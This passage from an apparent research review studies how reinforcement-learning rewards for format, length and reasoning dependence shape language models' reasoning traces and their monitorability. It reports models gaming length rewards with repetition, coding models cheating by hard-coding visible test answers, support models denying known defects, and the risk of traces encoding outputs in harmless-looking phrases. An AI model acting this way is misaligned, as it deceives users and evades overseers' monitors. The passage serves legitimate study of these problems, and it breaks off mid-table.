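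On hard mathematics, a model may reason in writing without being required to. Rewarding right answers was enough to bring written reasoning back even though the prompt discouraged it, much as it was for the small transformers in Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiment. But Qwen3 already had a thinking mode for training to recover. A model without one might not produce enough useful reasoning for the reward to amplify, and on an easier task, responses with right answers might not resemble thinking any more than those with wrong answers.

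### Vision models trained with and without reasoning

Written steps should matter least in tasks like recognising what is in a picture. In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained two- and seven-billion-parameter models that take both images and text. In the version with reasoning, the prompt asked for a reasoning trace, and following the required format earned as much reward as a correct answer. The version without reasoning asked for the answer directly, had no format reward, and required the output to match the correct answer exactly.

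On image classification, the two-billion-parameter model averaged 84.4% across 11 datasets when trained without reasoning and 81.3% when trained with it. It did better without reasoning on nine datasets and equally well either way on another. Training on ImageNet, one of the 11, took 94 minutes without reasoning and 1,587 with it. In the models that had to reason, traces became sharply shorter at certain points in training, and accuracy rose at about the same time.

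Li, Zhong and colleagues added two more versions. In one, the model had to answer before writing its reasoning. In the other, it could choose whether to reason and earned the format reward either way. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Model size | Reasoning before answer | Reasoning after answer | No reasoning | Model decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVBench (counting and spatial relations) | 2B | 70.4 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
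| | 7B | 80.4 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| PuzzleVQA (visual patterns) | 2B | 52.5 | 64.7 | 70.9 | 75.5 |
| | 7B | 66.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 85.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 2B | 44.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| | 7B | 64.6 | 62.0 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| MathVision (harder mathematics) | 2B | 16.5 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| | 7B | 21.7 | 21.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

Reasoning before the answer improved the larger model's accuracy on both mathematics tests and the smaller model's on the harder test. In the other cases it made little difference or lowered accuracy, by as much as 18 points on the visual puzzles.

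The version with reasoning after the answer is a useful control, because text written after an answer can't have influenced it. Compared with the version without reasoning, the larger model gained 5.5 points on MathVista from reasoning first and 2.9 points from reasoning afterwards. On MathVision, the two orders did equally well. Some of the benefit of training with reasoning therefore doesn't seem to come from the model using its trace to find the answer. Practising explanations may improve the model in some other way. The version without reasoning also had a stricter answer check, which could account for part of the gap between it and the other two.

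When the model could choose between reasoning and answering directly, it began with a mixture of the two and settled on one for each task. On mathematics, the larger model settled on reasoning and the smaller one on answering directly. Li, Zhong and colleagues had found that the smaller model's compulsory reasoning was mostly trivial and added nothing to the answer. So the requirement seems to have kept the smaller model writing text it would otherwise have dropped. Dropping it wasn't always better, since the smaller model did worse on MathVision without it.

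The required reasoning traces also sometimes contradicted the answers. The researchers had GPT-4o extract the answer stated in each trace and compared it with the one in the answer tags. Mismatches were more common on puzzles and other reasoning tasks than on classification. When the two answers disagreed, the one in the tags was right much more often, so the model must have been drawing on something other than the conclusion it had just written.

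He, Tan and Peng (2026) have since acted on these results. In *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, they trained their models to identify plants and animals without written reasoning by default. But the pattern doesn't hold for every task. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, and found that models trained without reasoning improved but still performed worse than those trained with it. According to *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025), thinking was essential for the models it tested, even on visual tasks that depend more on recognition than reasoning.

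### Swapping the reasoning behind an image score

Comparing accuracy shows whether reasoning helps, but not how a trained model uses its trace. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, tested this by altering the traces of models that rate the technical quality of images. The models write an assessment and then a score, and training rewards scores that agree with the average human rating.

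The main measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks a set of images in the same order as people do and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The researchers first gave the model an image with the trace it had written for a different image. If the model relied on the trace, its score should match the quality of the other image. They also replaced the trace with filler of the same length. The table shows results on KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted images, for models before and after training on images from that set.

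| Model | Original trace | Swapped trace: match with the image shown | Swapped trace: match with the other image | Filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Before training, the models' answers followed the swapped trace and hardly depended on the image. After training, the smaller model's answers mostly followed the image, while the larger model's still depended more on the trace. The swap hardly affected a second version of the smaller model, which was trained to rank pairs of images. Its correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

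The filler results complicate this, because even the untrained models did as well with filler as with their own traces. Their performance didn't depend on the content of the trace, but they followed it when it was there, much as Cox and colleagues' models followed misleading traces on anachronisms.

Li, Zhu and colleagues describe the change in the smaller model as weaker dependence on the trace. The model could also have become better at judging images, which would give it good reason to disregard a description that clearly doesn't fit. A test that uses a trace from another image makes these two explanations hard to separate.

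The trained models' traces were still better. When the untrained 7B model scored images using the trained model's traces for the same images, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained 7B model reached 0.88 with the untrained model's traces, close to the 0.89 it achieved with its own. At this size, training had improved both the traces and the model's ability to score well without better traces. At 32B, the trained model fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when given the untrained model's traces, so it depended more on the better text. This conflicts with the idea, suggested by Lanham and colleagues' results, that larger models always depend less on their reasoning.

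A final experiment shows that the reward does not depend on how the model reaches a good score. The researchers added a neutral sentence to each prompt, repeating it eight times for most of the better images and writing it once for most of the worse ones. A model trained this way reached a correlation of 0.89 when the test images followed the same pattern and 0.59 when the pattern was reversed. A model trained with the repetitions assigned at random reached 0.82 in both cases. The first model had learned to use the length of the prompt, which has nothing to do with the image.

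### Agents whose reasoning stops tracking the situation

When an agent reasons before each of a series of actions, a useful trace has to change as the situation does. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, found that the trace sometimes stops changing. They trained agents that see images to play a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The agents wrote a thought before each action, and only the action affected the reward.

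Early in training, the agent's thoughts lost their variety. At two stages of one run, it wrote that it should add "10" to its formula, regardless of its cards and the formula so far, and then did so. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. It occurred in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and doubling training to 30,000 steps didn't fix it.

Thought collapse came with poor performance, unlike the performative reasoning seen on easy questions. The agent began taking invalid actions and lost reward. It seems to have succeeded too rarely for the reward to guide it. Wei and colleagues' solution was to have a second model correct each thought and to train the agent to imitate the corrections, while reinforcement learning continued to train its actions. *RAGEN* (2025) reports a similar problem in language-model agents. Without rewards that take account of the reasoning, the agents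 hardly learned to reason over several turns and could fall back on shallow strategies or describe situations that didn't exist.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied a less visible form of the problem. A model can write varied text that still has nothing to do with its situation. To detect this, they divide the variety of the traces into two parts. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the trace, then

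$$H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The total variety of the traces, $H(Z)$, is the sum of the information they carry about the input, $I(X; Z)$, and their variation when the input stays the same, $H(Z \mid X)$. Developers often monitor only the second term, which can stay high even when the traces no longer depend on the input. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

A matching test estimates the link between traces and their prompts. For every trace in a batch, the test calculates how likely the model would have been to write it after each of the prompts, and checks whether the real prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, traces that had lost all connection to their prompts would be matched correctly about 1.6% of the time.

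In their training runs, mostly with Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles, mathematics and navigation, this measure often fell well before the agents' success rate did. A fixed penalty of 0.1 for leaving out the required tags kept the tags in place but did not keep the reasoning relevant. Some runs had almost perfect formatting even though their traces contained little information about the input.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to prompts on which every response earns nearly the same reward. The advantages for these prompts contain little information about which reasoning was better. But training usually includes other terms, such as a bonus for varied text and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which act on every prompt regardless of the reward. When rewards barely differ, these terms dominate the update and can make the reasoning less specific to its input.

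They tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, by updating the model on only a quarter of the prompts at each step. The agent solved 21.1% of puzzles and scored 0.95 on the measure of input dependence when trained on the prompts whose rewards varied most, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 when trained on those whose rewards varied least. Choosing prompts with varied rewards also improved average performance for every model and algorithm they tried, although it lowered results on some tasks.

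This explanation applies both to questions a model always gets right and to those it always fails. It gives a reason why traces on these questions could get worse during training, whereas the earlier argument from the reward implied only that nothing would improve them.

A trace that is the same for every input can't contain the working for a particular one, so a very low input-dependence score is good evidence that the agent isn't reasoning in its text. A high score shows that the text fits the situation, but not that it drives the action, which the agent might have chosen before writing any of it.

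None of these studies varied the size of a penalty for missing reasoning and measured how much the answers depended on the trace. Yu and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for reasoning with one that ruled it out. Li, Zhong and colleagues changed the prompt, the format reward and the answer check together, and measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues kept their penalty at 0.1. Their results show that agents can write empty reasoning even with a small penalty in place, but not whether a larger penalty, or none, would have changed how much the agents relied on what they wrote.

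## Training runs that reward length or penalise short reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues varied a reasoning requirement, a penalty for reasoning below a minimum length. They first trained models without it, then repeated the training at four minimum lengths on the tasks where the reasoning traces had shrunk to almost nothing.

### A minimum length for tasks without a checker

RLVR needs a program that can check answers, which rules out tasks such as writing proofs. The researchers wanted a reward that would also work there, and needed only a reference answer, $a^*$, for each question $q$. The model wrote a trace $z$, and its reward was the log-probability that it then gave to the reference answer:

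$$R(z) = \log \pi(a^* \mid q, z)$$

A trace that makes the reference answer ten times as likely adds about 2.3 to the reward. This reward changes even when the trace has only a small effect on the reference answer's likelihood, whereas a check of the final answer can only return right or wrong. The reward should therefore favour useful reasoning on any task where reasoning helps.

They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with three billion parameters. Two of their datasets contained mathematics problems with short answers. The other two, NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (general instructions), had mostly long answers that no program could check. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model to give the reference answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. The table uses perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the reference answer a higher probability. The token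 counts include formatting, which takes up 5 tokens even when the trace is empty.

| Task and model | Tokens in trace before training | Tokens in trace after training | Perplexity, trained with trace | Perplexity, trained without trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NuminaProof, Llama | 474 | 9 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| NuminaProof, Qwen | 226 | 5 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Alpaca, Llama | 134 | 14 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
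| Alpaca, Qwen | 84 | 17 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| MATH, Llama | 327 | 299 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| MATH, Qwen | 222 | 381 | 1.55 | 1.99 |

The traces almost disappeared on proofs and general instructions, where the models did as well as those trained without traces. On MATH, the traces shrank at first and then recovered. Llama solved 43% of the problems, compared with 14% for the version that answered directly, and Qwen solved 57%, compared with 18%.

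Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer only a partial explanation for the shrinkage. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems from the untrained models. Among traces for the same question, the reference answer tended to be less likely after longer ones. Their training algorithm, like GRPO, compares traces written for the same question, so it favoured shorter ones at the start. Pooling the traces from all the proof questions would have hidden this, because the overall correlation between trace length and the likelihood of the reference answer was slightly positive.

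The untrained models also gave the reference answer a higher probability straight after the question than after a trace, perhaps because they had little practice at answering after one. To test this, the researchers first trained Llama to give the reference answers after its own traces. With this added step, reinforcement learning on the proofs shortened the traces to about 100 to 200 tokens, rather than to almost nothing. But the reference answers were still no more likely than without a trace, so lack of practice partly explains why the traces shrank but not why the reasoning failed to help.

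They suggest that a long answer may contain enough tokens for the model to work through the problem internally while it writes. A proof also spells out its own steps, so a separate trace may add little. Another possibility is that useful long traces take longer to learn, because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. If so, keeping the traces long should have improved the results.

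The researchers tested this with a minimum-length penalty. They based the deduction per missing token on the first 40 training steps, but figures for a whole run suggest its rough size. When the reward was the average log-probability per token of the answer, Llama gained about 0.17 on the proofs while its traces got 465 tokens shorter. That is about 0.00036 per token, so a trace 200 tokens too short would lose about 0.07.

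On both tasks, higher thresholds led both models to keep longer traces but give the reference answers a lower probability. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model had the same two effects.

A length requirement can therefore make a model write reasoning that it would do better without. The answers may still have depended on the traces, because traces that made no difference would have done no harm. The traces may have interfered with the answers, or the penalty may have steered training away from improving the answers, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also covers only small models. Tang and colleagues trained with a related reward for about ten times as long, and they eventually got better results on long answers with traces than without.

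### The cosine reward

Traces can also grow without any reward for length. Edward Yeo and colleagues showed this in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned to imitate another model's long traces. They rewarded only correct answers. The responses grew until many no longer fitted in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, and accuracy collapsed. They designed the cosine reward to control this growth. For a response of $L$ tokens and a limit of $L_{\max}$,

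$$r(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at zero length and $r_L$ is the reward as the response approaches the limit. (The formula in the paper's appendix has these two the wrong way round, judging by the paper's own definitions.) Right and wrong answers have separate values. In the main setting, the reward for a right answer falls from 2 to 1 as the response gets longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10.

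| Share of maximum length | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just under 100% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.00 | −10 |
| Wrong answer | −10.00 | −8.54 | −5.00 | −1.46 | 0.00 | −10 |

The reward mostly favours long responses, although right answers earn more when they are short. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$ however much it writes. A very short response earns $12p - 10$ on average, and one just under the length limit earns $p$. The long response earns more whenever $p$ is below about 91%, even though the extra text does not make the answer more likely to be right.

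The cosine reward stabilised response length and accuracy during training and improved results on later tests. The large penalty for reaching the limit presumably helped. In another setting, Yeo and colleagues removed that penalty, gave every wrong answer 0, and made the reward for right answers rise with length, from 0 to 10. The traces then grew explosively, and performance fell because the model often failed to finish.

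With enough training, the model also earned the length reward on hard questions by lengthening its traces with repetition instead of solving the problem. The word "alternatively" became less common, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches. This is expected under the reward, because when the model can't solve a question, it can reduce its penalty only by writing more.

The researchers applied a penalty of 0.05 to each token in any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. Penalising only the repeated tokens worked better than penalising the whole response, probably because it showed the model where the repetition was. The traces became shorter and test results improved. When the model was getting few answers right, however, the cosine reward gave a stronger incentive for length, so the repetition penalty had to be stronger.

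A rule like this removes only the easiest kind of filler. A model could still repeat the same calculation in different words, or write irrelevant sentences that never repeat. Sinha and colleagues' limit on blank lines in Chart-RVR had the same weakness.

### Longer responses that never finish

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried a simpler length reward:

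$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + C$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The longest wrong response gets a reward of 0 and even the shortest right response gets about 1, so padding a wrong answer can never raise its reward above that of a right one.

Accuracy still fell, because fewer responses finished within the context window as they grew longer, and an unfinished response contains no answer. The reward allows this because it ranks right answers above wrong ones only when a question's responses include both. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and an algorithm that compares them with each other will favour the longest. This pressure continues until responses start to reach the context limit.

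Chen and colleagues also tried training on questions and responses selected so that the right answers were longer, and had similar problems. Another reward counted words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", up to 20. It lengthened the responses without the same loss of accuracy, though a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

They conclude that longer responses result from successful training rather than cause it. Their measurements of finished models are consistent with this. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 8,059 tokens when it was right and 14,696 when it was wrong. Some of that gap must come from harder questions, which require longer responses and produce more errors, but the gap still means that length alone is a poor sign of good reasoning.

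### Training on format and length alone

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded length without checking any answers, and their models got much better at mathematics. Their format reward was 1 if a response followed the usual conventions for a mathematical solution and a program could read the answer as valid mathematics. It did not matter whether the answer was right. If the format was correct, a response could also earn a length reward, which depended on its share $x$ of the 3,072-token maximum:

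$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x > p \end{cases}$$

With $p$ set to 0.5, this reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at 1,536 tokens, then falls to −1 at the maximum length. The table gives average percent accuracy on three mathematics tests. All of these models had already received extra training in mathematics.

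| Starting model | Before training | Reward for right answers | Reward for format | Reward for format and length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

Xin and colleagues attribute this to abilities the models already had. The Qwen models often solved a problem at least once in 64 attempts but were much less reliable on a single attempt. Learning to write a tidy solution with a readable answer took about 15 training steps and produced more than 85% of the improvement. The gains from training on format alone then levelled off, and adding the length reward improved most of the models further.

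Rewarding right answers worked best for three of the four models in the table. The exception, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, did better when rewarded for format and length, but this is weak evidence that checking answers is unnecessary. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, and the model's lead on that test was two problems.

These results are compatible with the loss of accuracy that Chen and colleagues saw. Xin and colleagues used a reward that stops rising at half the maximum length. When they moved the peak to the maximum, responses soon reached the limit and were cut off in their study too. A moderate target can get a model to write out working it can already do, but a target at the limit leaves no room for the answer.

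The study measured accuracy but did not test whether the answers depended on the traces. Its reward couldn't favour a trace that led to a right answer over an equally long one that led to a wrong answer. If the trained models worked out their answers in writing, they probably learned to do so in earlier training.

### Paying for information instead of length

A developer might require long reasoning for oversight, even if it didn't improve accuracy. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Usman Anwar and colleagues tested how well that works by comparing a reward for length with a reward for traces that help predict the model's output.

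Their information reward uses the group of traces that GRPO already samples for each prompt. Suppose the model writes $n$ traces for a prompt and follows each with an output. Let $P_{ik}$ be the probability of output $i$ after the prompt and trace $k$, and let $T_i$ be the number of tokens in output $i$. The reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{P_{ii}}{\bar{P}_i}, \qquad \bar{P}_i = \frac{P_{i1} + \dots + P_{in}}{n}$$

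The numerator, $P_{ii}$, is the likelihood of the output given its own trace. The denominator, $\bar{P}_i$, is the average likelihood of the same output given each trace in the group. Dividing by $T_i$ stops long outputs from dominating. The average of this reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much knowing the trace helps predict the output when the prompt is already known.

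For example, suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If its probability is 0.8 after all four, the reward is 0. Filler that doesn't change the output gets no reward here, however long it is. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the output is right or honest. A trace that states a plan to cheat gets a high reward if it makes the cheating output more likely than the other traces do.

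To keep this under control, the researchers capped the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so that training concentrated on the least informative traces. They also limited how far the model could change the outputs that follow a given trace. Without that limit, the model could learn to use harmless phrases as a code for particular outputs.

The alternative reward was a fixed amount for every token in the trace. Most of the experiments used no other reward and did not limit how far the model could change. In several of them, the starting models' traces had already become poor indicators of what the models did.

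### Equal length, different usefulness

The clearest comparison used short Python problems. The model could see some of each problem's tests, and the researchers counted a program as cheating if it passed those but failed hidden ones. A monitor tried to identify the cheating programs from the trace alone. The researchers chose versions of the length-trained model whose traces had the same average length as those of the model trained with the information reward.

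| Training | Average tokens in trace | Programs that cheated | Programs that were correct | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Length reward | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward, no limit on change | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

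Making the traces more than four times as long barely helped the monitor. At the same length, the information reward let the monitor catch almost ten times as large a share of the cheating, though it still missed nearly two-thirds. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to 62% with the length reward and 17% with the information reward, mostly because there was less cheating.

The length reward lacked the limit on change, but this doesn't explain why the monitor did better under the information reward. The last row shows that removing the limit from the information reward raised detection further, though with many more false alarms and fewer correct programs. The limit probably does explain part of the difference in code quality.

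The model could have earned the information reward by copying its program into the trace. About 35% of the traces contained such copies, but when Anwar and colleagues deleted them, detection fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%. In a longer run with the length reward, the model padded its traces with copies of the program it was about to submit, and those copies accounted for almost everything the monitor caught.

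There is also good evidence that the code depended on the new traces. Given traces written by the model trained for information, the starting model wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own traces. The trained model reached 48.2% with the same traces, so almost all of the improvement in the code came through the text of the traces.

Cutting the traces short supported the same conclusion, with CIR rising from about 0.03 to 0.19 bits. A language model judged that the program followed the plan in the trace in 7% of cases before training and 79% afterwards. The starting model had often described a general solution and then written a program that just returned the answers to the visible tests.

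A second experiment used GPT-OSS-120B in customer-support conversations about products with known defects. The starting model often denied the defects, and a monitor reading its traces caught 39.5% of these denials. After training for information, the model denied fewer defects, the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, and the traces did not get longer. After training for length, the monitor caught 38.8% of denials, although the traces were three times as long as the starting model's, and many were repetitive lists of procedure. Of 800 responses, the monitor's score excludes 179 that never finished and another 37 with more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

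### Harmful requests

Anwar and colleagues then tested a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. This time the starting model's traces had not been degraded. A monitor read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing scores 50%.

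| Requests | Starting model | Length reward | Information reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 64.7% | 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 61.4% | 69.8% |

The information reward helped the monitor on all three while shortening the traces slightly. The length reward made prediction worse, but this is a weaker test of length than it appears. The researchers capped the reasoning at 500 tokens, and the starting model already averaged between 482 and 487, so the length reward could add hardly any. The result mainly shows the effect of rewarding a model for using the last few tokens under the cap.

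On these requests, the monitor improved without any increase in CIR, and on HarmBench CIR fell by almost two-thirds. The traces had become more informative about the response, even though the response depended on them less, or at least no more.

The partial traces suggest that a trace can become more useful by no longer misdescribing a decision the model would have made anyway. Before training, 69% of the partial traces that preceded a safe response on HarmBench contained a plan to comply with the request. The model often planned to help and then refused, which misled the monitor. After training for information, the figure was 24%, and the monitor's false alarms fell from 54% to 24%. The change was much smaller on the other two collections.

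### Restoring reasoning that training had shortened

The length reward worked best when the trace had lost its intermediate steps. The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write less by penalising responses longer than the median whenever all of its responses to a question were right. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the median trace shrank from 881 tokens to 261 and accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3%. On AIME problems, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 58.8%. Much of what the model had stopped writing must therefore have been useful.

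They then tried to restore the traces with each reward, this time adding the length bonus to a reward for right answers. A language model scored every trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of these two scores. Trace lengths in the table are averages for GPQA-Diamond and medians for the other tests.

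| Test | Shortened model | Information reward | Length reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.48 (331 tokens) | 3.66 (515 tokens) | 3.70 (754 tokens) |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.87 (89 tokens) | 3.91 (119 tokens) | 3.93 (180 tokens) |
| AIME | 3.63 (1,255 tokens) | 3.69 (1,637 tokens) | 3.80 (2,037 tokens) |

The length reward produced the highest score on every test, but with longer traces. On GPQA-Diamond, the information reward achieved about 80% of the length reward's improvement with 44% of the extra tokens. On AIME, it achieved about a third of the improvement with half of the extra tokens, so the length reward improved scores more per extra token there, although the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

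This outcome makes sense, because a model that has stopped showing its steps can use the extra length to write them out. In the shortened trace for one AIME problem, the model counted solutions at interval endpoints that the question had excluded, and answered 150 instead of 149. After training for information, it listed those solutions one by one and got the right answer. But the score measures how complete and readable a trace is, so a full and clear derivation would score well even if the model had written it to fit an answer it already had.

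The information reward ensures that a trace predicts the output, but this doesn't help a monitor that can't understand the trace. Without the limit on change, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped from 46.6% to 27.4%, traces grew to 1,931 tokens, and the monitorability score was lower than with the limit. Anwar and colleagues haven't established whether the gains would persist with further training or with a model that was trying to evade the monitor, and they haven't extended the method to agents that take many steps.

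### What length pressure buys

The effect of rewarding length on accuracy seems to depend on whether written steps help with the task and whether the reward stops rising before the response reaches its maximum length. When both conditions hold, rewarding length can bring out reasoning that a model already knows how to do. A minimum length for proofs failed the first condition, and a length reward that kept rising failed the second.

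There is much less evidence about dependence. The one useful comparison comes from the shortened version of GPT-OSS-120B, where Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' resampling test to find consequential passages. Before either reward, the average trace had 24 sentences. It had 35 after training for information and 55 after training for length. The share of GPQA-Diamond traces with at least one consequential passage rose from 37% to 42% with the information reward and to 44% with the length reward. With 198 questions, these increases in share could easily be chance, but they give no reason to think that a length reward always produces empty text. Anwar and colleagues report no CIR for the length reward in the coding or customer-support experiments, where the traces were most obviously padded.

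A longer trace helps a monitor when the problem is missing steps. It helps little when the trace describes something other than what the model is going to do, because the extra text can continue to describe the wrong thing. Even if finished models are easier to monitor when they think for longer, it doesn't follow that rewarding a model for writing more will make it easier to monitor. The coding models had traces of equal length, but the monitor caught 4% of the cheating in one case and 37% in the other.

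## Experiments that reward dependence on the reasoning

A model rewarded for right answers or longer traces can still write reasoning that its answers don't depend on. A developer could instead reward that dependence directly, since a training program can compute the same scores that researchers use to measure it. Two research groups tried this with the same score, CIR, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

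### Expert traces before reinforcement learning

Qinan Yu and colleagues considered that some traces in their training runs might be empty because the model could not write useful reasoning for those tasks, leaving the reward nothing useful to reinforce. They picked eight tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B had ended training with CIR and SR near zero, including matrix rotation, small sudokus and Go problems. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote worked solutions as if teaching a student. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

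Without expert traces, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. It ended between 0.18 and 0.28 with two or eight traces, and near 0.4 with 64 or 512. SR ended below 0.1 without traces, at about 0.65 with 64 and at about 0.75 with 512. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without traces and reached about 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces.

The reasoning requirement was the same in every run, so what the model could already write largely determined whether its answers came to depend on the traces. The gain in accuracy suggests that, once Qwen can write good steps, they help on at least some of its low-scoring tasks, which had seemed not to need them. But Qwen may also have learned how to solve the tasks from the expert traces, which could have improved its direct answers too, and the experiment has no control for that.

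### Adding the scores to the reward

Expert traces aren't always available, so Qinan Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of their scores to the reward for a right answer, $C$:

$$R = C + \beta \cdot \text{CIR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = C + \alpha \cdot \text{SR}$$

The experiments estimated CIR from ten cuts in each trace and used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for SR. With a reward weight of 1, both scores rose and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Three more runs with the CIR reward, at a weight of 0.8, ended with similar accuracy, although the models learned more slowly at first. On tasks that the starting model almost never solved, the extra rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy, because they contain no information about how to solve the task.

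Rewarding either score generally raised the other. This is some evidence of a real improvement, since a model that had only learned to do well on the truncation test wouldn't necessarily write traces that a second model could follow. The gains also remained on the stricter version of SR, which removes restatements of the question, so they didn't come only from copying the question into the trace.

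Some sample traces are less reassuring. In one task, the model had to find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The version trained for CIR wrote two long lists of three-digit numbers, with no calculation behind them, then answered 557. If a model invents a number and states it only in the last line, no earlier part of the trace makes that number likely, so CIR is close to its maximum of 1. Because the formula adds the CIR bonus to wrong answers too, such a trace could earn almost as much as a right answer with no bonus.

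SR can also reward a trace that doesn't lead to the model's answer. In one example, the version trained for SR worked through a sum in hexadecimal, reached 0x45befea53, and then answered −0xa. A verifier following the calculation would probably reach the same sum with or without the question. The two results would agree, so SR would be 1.

### What happened to the traces in a second test

In the CRoS paper, Xiao Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on puzzles about relationships among siblings, friends and colleagues, and on Survo puzzles, which involve filling in the missing numbers in a grid with known row and column totals. They compared several dependence scores as rewards, giving each one only when the answer was right. Every version also included the same small format reward, so the differences come from the added score.

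They tested the models on new problems of the same two kinds and on five unseen tasks where reasoning improves accuracy. The last column shows how often a trace acknowledged a planted hint that had changed the model's answer from right to wrong. The scrambled-order reward is the paper's proposed method.

| Score added to the reward | Accuracy, trained tasks | Accuracy, unseen tasks | Average tokens in trace | Hints acknowledged |
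| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 2.0% | 37.0% | 1,331 | 20.2% |
| None (right answers and format only) | 34.5% | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% |
| Early answering | 33.0% | 34.2% | 350 | 4.8% |
| CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% |
| Planted mistakes | 34.5% | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% |
| SR | 31.0% | 43.8% | – | 13.3% |
| Scrambled order | 34.5% | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% |

Training on either of the two truncation scores, early answering and CIR, produced traces less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary training, and accuracy on unseen tasks fell below that of the untrained model. A language model judged 52% of steps informative after ordinary training, 41% after training on early answering, and 31% after training on CIR. With either truncation reward, fewer than a third of the traces explicitly derived the final answer.

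A model can raise its truncation score by holding back information. Suppose it writes two traces that lead to the same right answer. In the first, it finds the answer halfway through and then checks it. The second scores higher because it gives no clue to the answer until the end.

| Share of trace kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | CIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trace: probability of final answer | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
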